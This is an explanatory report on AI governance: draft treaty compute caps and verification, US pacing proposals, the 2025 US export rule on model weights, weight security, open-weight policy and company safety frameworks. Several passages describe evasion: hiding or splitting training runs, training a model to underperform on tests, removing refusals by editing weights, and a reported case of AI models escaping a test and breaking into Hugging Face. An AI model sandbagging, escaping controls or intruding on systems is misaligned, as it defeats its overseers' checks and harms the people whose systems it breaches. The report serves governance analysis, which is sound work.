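Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the monitored range quickly, but reaching the cap would take about five years at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

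If one country suspected another of cheating, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and attacking data centres. Members would agree not to retaliate against these. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first. The others could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence.

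The inspection clause has a serious gap. A country must open a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based the clause, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its own Executive Council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving both everything the technical body learns.

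### Pacing towards a capability level

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace the frontier". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with ideas for pacing AI development within the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a chosen capability level, and describes its four options as tentative.

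The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving the leading models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to answer outside customers' requests.

A longer-lasting version would reserve, for example, at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Auditors working inside the company would check the shares. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage it from using that compute to get ahead of competitors, so the auditors would not have to decide whether a project really counted as safety research. The government would measure the models' abilities, perhaps with Epoch AI's capability index and some secret tests, and adjust the shares accordingly.

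Here the aim is to limit capability by controlling compute. The shares would need regular adjustment, because 5% of a growing total also grows. If a company came to own 20 times as many chips, the 5% left for training would equal all the compute it had before.

Instead of fixing compute shares, the government could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor can check when a model finished training much more easily than what it can do, but how much models improve in nine months may vary widely from year to year.

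Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would limit risk itself, as estimated by independent assessors. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month for each company. That is less strict than it sounds, since over a year it adds up to:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11, or 11%

They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective, which makes the rule vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. The rule would also depend on the kind of risk estimates that Heim and Koessler consider highly immature.

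The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would set thresholds for how far AI has taken over AI research. The government would act only after a company crossed one, by encouraging it to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications.

All these rules would be domestic, so the government could enforce them through its own regulators and courts. Lifland and colleagues think the government could start today with little preparation. They also expect US limits to slow China, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil from or steal. *AI 2040*, the international plan from their group, the AI Futures Project, goes much further. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and create "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence.

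### An agency that controls access to chips

Belfield would rely more on a reward than on threats. His International AI Agency would help countries develop common rules for advanced AI, check that they followed them and share the benefits of the technology. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

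Under Belfield's proposal, each country would begin by requiring developers to notify it before the largest training runs, which he defined in 2024 as those above 10^26 FLOP. Later it might require a risk assessment or approval in advance. Belfield wants to supervise the leading developers, so he expects the threshold to rise until it covers only a few leading systems. MIRI's cap would have to fall as training methods improved, because Scher and colleagues want to keep every developer below a certain level of danger.

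Auditors of large data centres would receive anonymous reports of chip use. They could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a supposedly idle chip didn't solve it in time, the chip might be running undeclared training. A government could halt a training run that broke the rules and stop the company from acquiring more chips. A country without certified rules would lose its imports.

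That penalty would matter most to countries with no chip industry and less to China, which makes some of its own AI chips and in 2026 was already limiting its companies' imports of Nvidia's H200.

### What one country can check about another

Counting chips at declared sites is the easiest check. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register and with manufacturers' sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that these inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. Some governments may refuse, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that they may see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty.

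Satellites can find large data centres without permission, by their buildings, heat and power lines. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting them to make sure nobody has secretly filled one with chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, which gives the following figures for the chips alone:

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration target |
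|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets come from an appendix to the draft and conflict with its main text, which allows 120 days for every cluster above the limit. Their pattern is still sensible because, except for the very largest clusters, each target falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first complete a forbidden run.

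Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Electricity use is a poor way to find training runs near the cap, because they can draw little power. According to figures Ansari cites, training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half the cap, and used 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

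To learn what chips have computed, inspectors need records. The developer could regularly save the weights during training and note which data it used in between. An inspector would pick a stretch at random, repeat it on a trusted machine and check that the same weights came out. Checking a small sample can be enough to catch a long run. Suppose a data centre divides its log into short blocks, forbidden work takes up 300 of them, and inspectors repeat each block with a probability of 1%. The chance that they check at least one forbidden block is:

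1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This works only if the log covers everything the chips did. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system that uses taps on the network cables to record the data passing between chips, so that a verifier can repeat the computation. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the pilot as a single rack of H200s, which is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

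Testing a rival's model is harder, because the rival chooses which model to hand over. It could submit a weak model, train a strong one to do badly on the tests, or keep its best one secret. The MIRI draft includes capability tests, mainly to decide whether the compute limits need changing. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

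### What works today

Ansari sorts hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working. The table shows some of those most relevant to a treaty.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, power monitoring, analysis of trade data |
| Needs engineering work | Chip registries, location checks that time a chip's reply |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant meters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
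| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

Some tools work only when the chips' owner cooperates. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but no one has systematically tested it against someone trying to fool it. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's built-in software. The H100 can also prove cryptographically what code it is running, but current versions do this for one chip at a time, while large training runs use thousands.

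Ansari doesn't think the hardware has to be impossible to break. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical. The greater danger is that it could hide a weakness in the chips during design or manufacture. For other kinds of tampering, it may be enough that they leave evidence, as breaking an inspector's seal does.

The MIRI draft would begin with human inspectors and cameras while engineers developed better tools. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, which would hinder training more than answering users' questions, because training needs much more communication between chips. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes equipment that rival countries could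 add quickly to existing data centres, without waiting for a new generation of chips.

### Why rivals find chips easier to verify

A country that joins such an agreement has to convince its rivals that it is not doing what the agreement forbids. It can try to do this by accounting for all its chips. Chips come from a few factories, can't be in two places at once, and need buildings and electricity when used in large numbers. A country can't account for every copy of a model's weights in this way, or prove that it has no better model than the one it submitted for testing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise calls compute one of the most promising things to verify.

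Arms control offers a precedent. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the main difference between the US and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963 was the number of on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven a year, and Moscow offered three. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but not underground.

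Chips lose much of this advantage when they are small and scattered. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

### Better methods and hidden chips

A fixed cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an ability that now needs 10^24 FLOP of training would need only 10^22 after about 4.2 years, and developers could then train for it without telling anyone. Sudden advances weaken the cap faster. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone equivalent to about two years of progress.

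To address this, the draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into faster AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a small enough number to make such monitoring conceivable, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could be hard to detect. In the United States, a publication ban would also raise the free-speech question that the courts never finally settled in the Bernstein case.

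The technical body's director could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but keeping it lower for more than 30 days would require the Executive Council's approval. Either the United States or China could therefore block a permanent reduction, which is a drawback because the cap may need to fall repeatedly.

Hidden chips are the other main worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hundred of them could reach the cap in 117 days while using too little power to attract attention. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 10,000 to finish in the same time, and intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of finding a site that large. The draft is therefore better at preventing secret runs on the scale of today's leading models than at enforcing its own cap. That may be enough at first, but it becomes less reassuring if better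 training methods make small runs dangerous.

A developer could also divide a run among many sites. Ansari cites an analysis in which someone hides BLOOM's training by splitting it into 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and one such project exchanged data between sites only once every 38 minutes. The MIRI draft would ban research into such training methods. It would also grant asylum to whistleblowers, who may be the best source of information about sites that satellites cannot find.

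### The cost, and whether governments would agree

Gamers and most hobbyists would notice little. A university with three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, though it could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely from a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI models, but companies could no longer build better general-purpose ones, which would be the main loss. Scher and colleagues accept this loss and acknowledge that the agreement would also give up the US lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and hurt financial markets. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these sacrifices, so a reader who puts the danger much lower will probably think the draft gives up far too much.

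They also conceded in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a broader objection to the AI Futures Project's international plan, which would cover about 99% of the world's AI compute. Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal that a country has broken a promise, but can't give the country a reason to keep it as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. The MIRI draft supplies a reason by threatening force, which is believable against a small country but much less so between two nuclear powers.

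Governments have at least begun to discuss the danger. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of American, Chinese and British researchers, examined what the two countries might be able to verify about each other's AI.

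The official statements that month were much vaguer. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a commitment to human control, with independent checks. As reported, none of these statements specified a compute limit, a number of chips, a rule for weights or a test score. Governments would have to agree on what to measure before inspectors could check whether a country was keeping AI under human control.

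## Model weights as a controlled item: the 2025 US rule and open-weight release

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful model, but they are much less useful once someone obtains a model that another company has trained. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to address both problems. BIS reasoned that a hostile country could not use a leading model without its weights, or train its own without thousands of advanced chips. The rule therefore extended the chip controls to the whole world and added an entry for weights, 4E091, to the export control list.

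### The licence for closed weights

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used compute as the trigger because it judged compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any other country. BIS would normally have refused one if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed places, which included Britain, Japan and Taiwan. However, companies from the listed places could have received weights without a licence if they kept them out of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American company could have kept a copy in Brazil to serve customers there, but could not normally have given one to a Brazilian company.

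This exception also required secure storage. Perkins Coie lists the conditions as baseline security for chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and personnel standards. Companies had until January 2026 to meet them, eight months longer than they had for the rest of the rule.

The rule placed no new limits on using a model over the internet. BIS wanted people worldwide to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in places it trusted. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that the company hosted itself.

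Weights trained abroad also fell under 4E091 if the developer used chips subject to US export rules. BIS had found that many foreign developers used such chips. It also told American cloud companies to be suspicious when the US subsidiary of a company from outside the listed places wanted to train a model this large, because the parent might download the weights.

BIS treated distillation much more strictly than the EU does. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one closed model, the developer had to add the compute that went into training that other model. A small model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly on the answers of a closed one trained with 5 × 10^26, stays below the EU threshold. Under the US rule its total, ignoring the compute spent on generating the answers, would have been:

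5 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^26 = 5.05 × 10^26 FLOP

The small model's weights would have needed a licence, however weak the model was.

### A limit that moved with open models

The rule exempted published weights of any size. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could therefore have published them for everyone without one. The encryption rules of the 1990s had a similar gap, since people could export a book of code but not a floppy disk with the same code. Few companies would have published their weights just to avoid a licence, because they would have been giving away their product.

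BIS also exempted models built from published weights using up to 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations, about six times the total compute used to build DeepSeek's R1. In some cases it allowed more.

A second exemption covered closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. BIS argued that nobody would bother to steal these. In effect, the compute limit was:

limit = the larger of 10^26 and X

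X is the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks with the most efficient published training methods. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. To give companies some certainty, the rule did not let X fall when training methods improved.

Goodman and colleagues argued in the 1990s that a limit on supercomputers must stay above the level that governments cannot control. The second exemption applied this principle to model weights, where the uncontrollable level is that of the best open model. The limit would have risen as open models improved, without the repeated revisions that the MTOPS limit needed.

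The rule exempted models based on the number of operations used to train them, rather than their capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), describes the exempt models less exactly, as "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". Suppose the open-weight model trained with the most operations had used 3 × 10^26, and a company used secret methods to train a model with 2 × 10^26 that outperformed every open-weight model. The company's weights would have been exempt, even though they would have been an attractive target for theft.

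The opposite error was also possible. If matching an excellent open model took only 4 × 10^25 operations, the limit would have stayed at 10^26. An inefficiently trained closed model that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then have needed a licence even if it was worse than the open model. This error seems more likely, because Chinese developers have often trained their open models with little compute and published their methods.

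### What became of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. These complaints were mostly about the chip limits, but the announcement also covered the control on model weights. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as "now defunct". BIS did not formally cancel it until November 2026.

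BIS never enforced 4E091, so there is no record of how well it would have worked. It is still the most detailed attempt to base a rule on model weights.

### Why anyone would control the file

The developer of a hosted model can refuse a customer's requests, keep logs and close the account, but someone who has the weights can run the model privately for as long as they like. BIS warned that a terrorist group with the weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model".

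The holder can also remove the model's trained refusals, sometimes without further training. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A model represents a request as long lists of numbers as it processes the text. In each model, the researchers found one pattern in these lists that was strong when the model was about to refuse and weak otherwise. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce this pattern, it stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all its other abilities.

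Developers also cannot recall open weights after release, a point that Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*. If a developer later discovers that its hosted model can help make a pathogen, it can add a filter or take the model offline, but the developer of an open model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch.

### Protecting weights from theft

RAND, an American research organisation, published the standard work on this in 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, and defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

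| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

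RAND recommended that companies keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and restrict the software used to access them. It thought that companies could not reach level 5 at the time without help from governments.

Some companies have since tightened their security. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These protections were aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, not the state attackers at the top of RAND's scale.

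AI has also become much better at hacking, so RAND's estimates of the people and money an attack requires are probably out of date. A small group with a good model may now manage what once took ten experts. A model may also break in without a criminal directing it, as OpenAI models did in July 2026 when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The intruder could even be one of a company's own models, which work inside the network that holds its weights.

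### How far behind the open models are

Stealing a closed model's weights gains a thief little if an equally good open-weight model is free. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports a similar gap in general ability, with Kimi K3 in July roughly matching the best public models from early in the year.

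Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel had earlier estimated in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that open models were about 15% behind closed ones in performance. A lag measured in months is more useful to a regulator, because it shows roughly how long a control on a closed model can matter. With the current lag, a licence requirement for a model's weights would lose much of its purpose about half a year after release, at least for hacking. BIS gave companies eight extra months to secure their storage, which is longer than that half-year.

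The control would still delay access to each new model's capabilities. The value of this delay depends on the danger. Software companies can use a few months' lead to find and fix many of the flaws that a new model could exploit. A few months helps much less against a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer. The lag also measures only how far open models trail the closed models that outsiders can test. Companies often use stronger models internally before release, so a thief who stole one of those might gain a longer lead.

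Controls on weights also do little to stop open developers from catching up. A developer can distil a closed model by training another model on its answers, and the 2025 rule left those answers available to anyone with an internet connection.

### What governments can control after publication

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Published weights are an extreme case because they are released to be copied. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at publication but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". Such controls have to restrict something scarcer than the weights.

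Chips are scarcer, but a single user needs few of them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1

One ordinary server with eight H200s can therefore run it. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies from the equivalent of about 758 H100s, and even the MIRI draft treaty wouldn't require such a server to be registered. Smaller open models run on a laptop. Chip controls can make it hard to serve a dangerous open model to millions of people, or to run thousands of copies at once, but they won't stop a small group from using one.

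Many users of large open models rent them from hosting companies. These hosts can watch for misuse, turn customers away or stop offering a model. Truth on the Market says that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act. A serious attacker could still download the weights and avoid the hosts, so hosts' controls work better against casual misuse.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that the US Treasury also called sanctions on Chinese developers "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned against broad limits on open models. Sharma thinks Chinese companies are giving the weights away to sell the services around them. If so, sanctions could hurt that business and perhaps discourage the next release, but the weights already published would stay online.

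A government has the most control just before publication, when the developer still has the only copies. For most of the leading open models, that government is China's. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, examines a July speech in which Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for "security and controllability". Some observers took the first call as a promise that releases would continue, but Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China required licenses for releases, that would probably slow the spread of powerful open weights more than anything the US could do alone.

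### Weights and free speech

If the US government required a licence to publish weights, a developer could argue that the requirement violated the First Amendment, as Daniel Bernstein did about his encryption code. The 2025 rule mostly avoided this challenge by exempting publication.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance (2025)*, a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. People can't understand a file of 405 billion numbers by reading it, as they can source code, and no person chose the numbers. An essay in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, likewise argues that there is no general right to distribute weights.

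The First Amendment protects music, even though a digital recording of a song is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, so the fact that people can't read model weights does not settle whether they are protected. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression. On that view, courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The essay does not analyze models trained on protein structures or games, and assumes that these have the same protection as scientific data. A protein-design model such as ESM3 could then be easier to restrict than a chatbot, which might help regulators worried about biological weapons.

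Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike the system down just when the government needed it. The Supreme Court set out these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review a refusal quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case. Written criteria must also limit officials' discretion.

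Export licensing falls well short of this. The 2018 export control law let BIS issue the 2025 rule without first asking for public comment. It also exempts BIS from much of the ordinary law on court review, although companies can still bring constitutional challenges. *Freedman* would also be awkward to apply to AI. Testing a powerful model properly takes much longer than the two hours a censor needs to watch a film, and a short deadline might force officials to approve a model they did not yet understand.

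### The case for openness

BIS exempted open weights partly because they would have been hard to control, but also because it judged in January 2025 that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It based that judgement partly on knowing of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Small research groups can test open models for safety and study defences against cyberattacks, and small companies can adapt them to uses that the big developers neglect, such as translation applications (BIS's example).

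Access to the weights is particularly important for safety research. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal pattern only because they could inspect and edit the models' internals. Their finding helps people who want to remove safeguards, but it also shows developers how fragile those safeguards are.

Openness also limits the power of a few companies. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and many cannot afford to rely entirely on closed ones. With open weights, they can adapt a model to their own language and laws, and nobody else can switch it off. The article also argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would drive users towards Chinese models. Truth on the Market argues that a mix of open and closed models improves security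 by helping defensive AI tools spread.

These are good reasons not to ban open models, but they don't settle whether a developer should have to check a model before releasing it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says developers of open models, like those of closed ones, should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The case for checking is arguably stronger for open models, because a developer cannot correct a mistake after release. A piece in Just Security argues against export controls on open models because developers would have to check who each user was, which would defeat the purpose of open access. A review before release would avoid that problem, since the developer would test the model once and wouldn't need to check who used it.

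Developers may also be able to make open models safer by filtering their training data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text useful for making biological weapons. When further trained on the missing knowledge for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, these models resisted learning it far better than models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

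### When two files are the same model

A rule about weights has to specify which files it covers. A list of forbidden files would be the simplest way to do this, but it would miss altered copies. The list would identify each file by a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Identical copies have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one.

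People often change a model's weights for ordinary reasons. Many quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that it takes up less memory. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model shrinks from about 810 gigabytes to just over 200 when stored at four bits per weight instead of 16. Nearly every stored number changes, but the model usually keeps most of its ability. People also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two versions fine-tuned from the same original. The merged model may have skills from both versions, but its weights file will differ from each of theirs.

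The file can even be changed without changing the model. The units within a layer can go in any order as long as their connections move with them. A layer of three units has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equivalent arrangements. Some layers in Llama's largest model have more than 53,000 units, so an astronomical number of different files give essentially the same answers.

Fine-tuning creates a further problem, because the changes can travel separately. A common method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical add-on consists of two thin blocks with 16 columns or rows:

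2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the original 16.8 million

The add-on works only with the original model. If the original is open, anyone can download it and combine the two, so sending a small, harmless-looking file across a border can give the recipient a dangerous capability.

The 2025 rule dealt with most of this by counting all the training behind a model, so the total for a fine-tuned copy included the operations used to train the original. For weights produced abroad, a note explicitly included fine-tuned and quantised versions. The notes to 4E091 did not mention merging. If somebody merged two closed models that had each taken 6 × 10^25 operations to train, it is unclear whether BIS would have added the figures together and required a licence.

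Under the EU's one-third rule, someone who lightly modifies a model does not take on a provider's duties. The US rule applied to the weights themselves, so a lightly modified copy of a controlled model was still controlled, regardless of who modified it.

A model's history is useful only if officials can establish it. An honest developer has records, but a thief might fine-tune stolen weights, rearrange them and present the result as an original model. Sally Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that statistical tests comparing two sets of weights can often reveal whether one descends from the other, even after further training or deliberate rearrangement. But the tester needs both sets, and a thief who runs the model privately will not hand one over. A distilled model is even harder to trace, because it may share no weights with its teacher and resemble it only in its answers. Testing what a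 model can do avoids the question of descent, since two models with the same dangerous ability get the same result whatever their weights.

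## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

The most developed rules based on what a model can do are those AI companies have written for themselves. In a typical framework, the company describes an ability it considers dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and promises stronger protections once a model has it or might have it. The capability threshold triggers the protections, but what they control varies. The company may block some answers, limit who can use the model, or guard the weights more closely.

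Anthropic published the first company safety framework with capability thresholds in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. EU law compares a model with the most advanced ones, whereas the companies' thresholds describe particular kinds of harm, so a dangerous model stays above them even after other models overtake it.

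### The three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known types of weapon. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if a team that already has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use it in place of a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

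At CB-1, Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate AI programs called classifiers screen questions and answers for weapons work. Vetted users can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model to get around its protections. Anthropic also tightens security around the weights. At CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It thinks the industry as a whole would probably need security near RAND's level 4, which should stop routine operations by leading state hacking agencies, but it doesn't promise to reach that level on its own.

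Until February 2026, as GovAI explains, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The company now says that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but the threshold now constrains Anthropic less than it did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to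 release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and points out that a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber level if the help it gives with high-impact attacks would add severe expected harm. Before releasing such a model, Google has to make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends protecting the model's weights at about RAND's security level 2, which should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets.

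Anthropic and OpenAI both define some of their thresholds relative to a fixed point in the past. The baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023, and the baseline for OpenAI's High level in biology is the tools of 2021. If each new model were compared only with the one before it, a company could reach a very dangerous capability through a series of small gains without any single model crossing the threshold.

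None of these thresholds is defined by a test score. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below the threshold, because it had found that its best tests changed too often to write into a policy. The change makes sense technically, but outsiders can no longer tell from a test result whether a model passed.

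Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework has no cyber threshold, though the company does restrict help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. These cyber restrictions may be as strict as anything a threshold would require, but nobody can check them against a published commitment.

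### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. To deploy a model without the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had to show that it was below the capability threshold, so uncertainty was enough to require them.

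The biology tests for Opus 4 included questions about viruses, laboratory planning tasks, an attempt to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and interviews by experts. The most direct evidence came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports an average score of 25% without Claude and 63% with Opus 4, about 2.5 times as high, with a margin of 13 points either way for each average.

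Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Perrigo (2025), a reporter for *TIME*, that Opus 4 had advised novices better than earlier models. Anthropic had ruled out that any previous model had crossed the threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it, and it released Opus 4 with the classifiers and the tighter security. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, did not need them. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without firm proof that it was.

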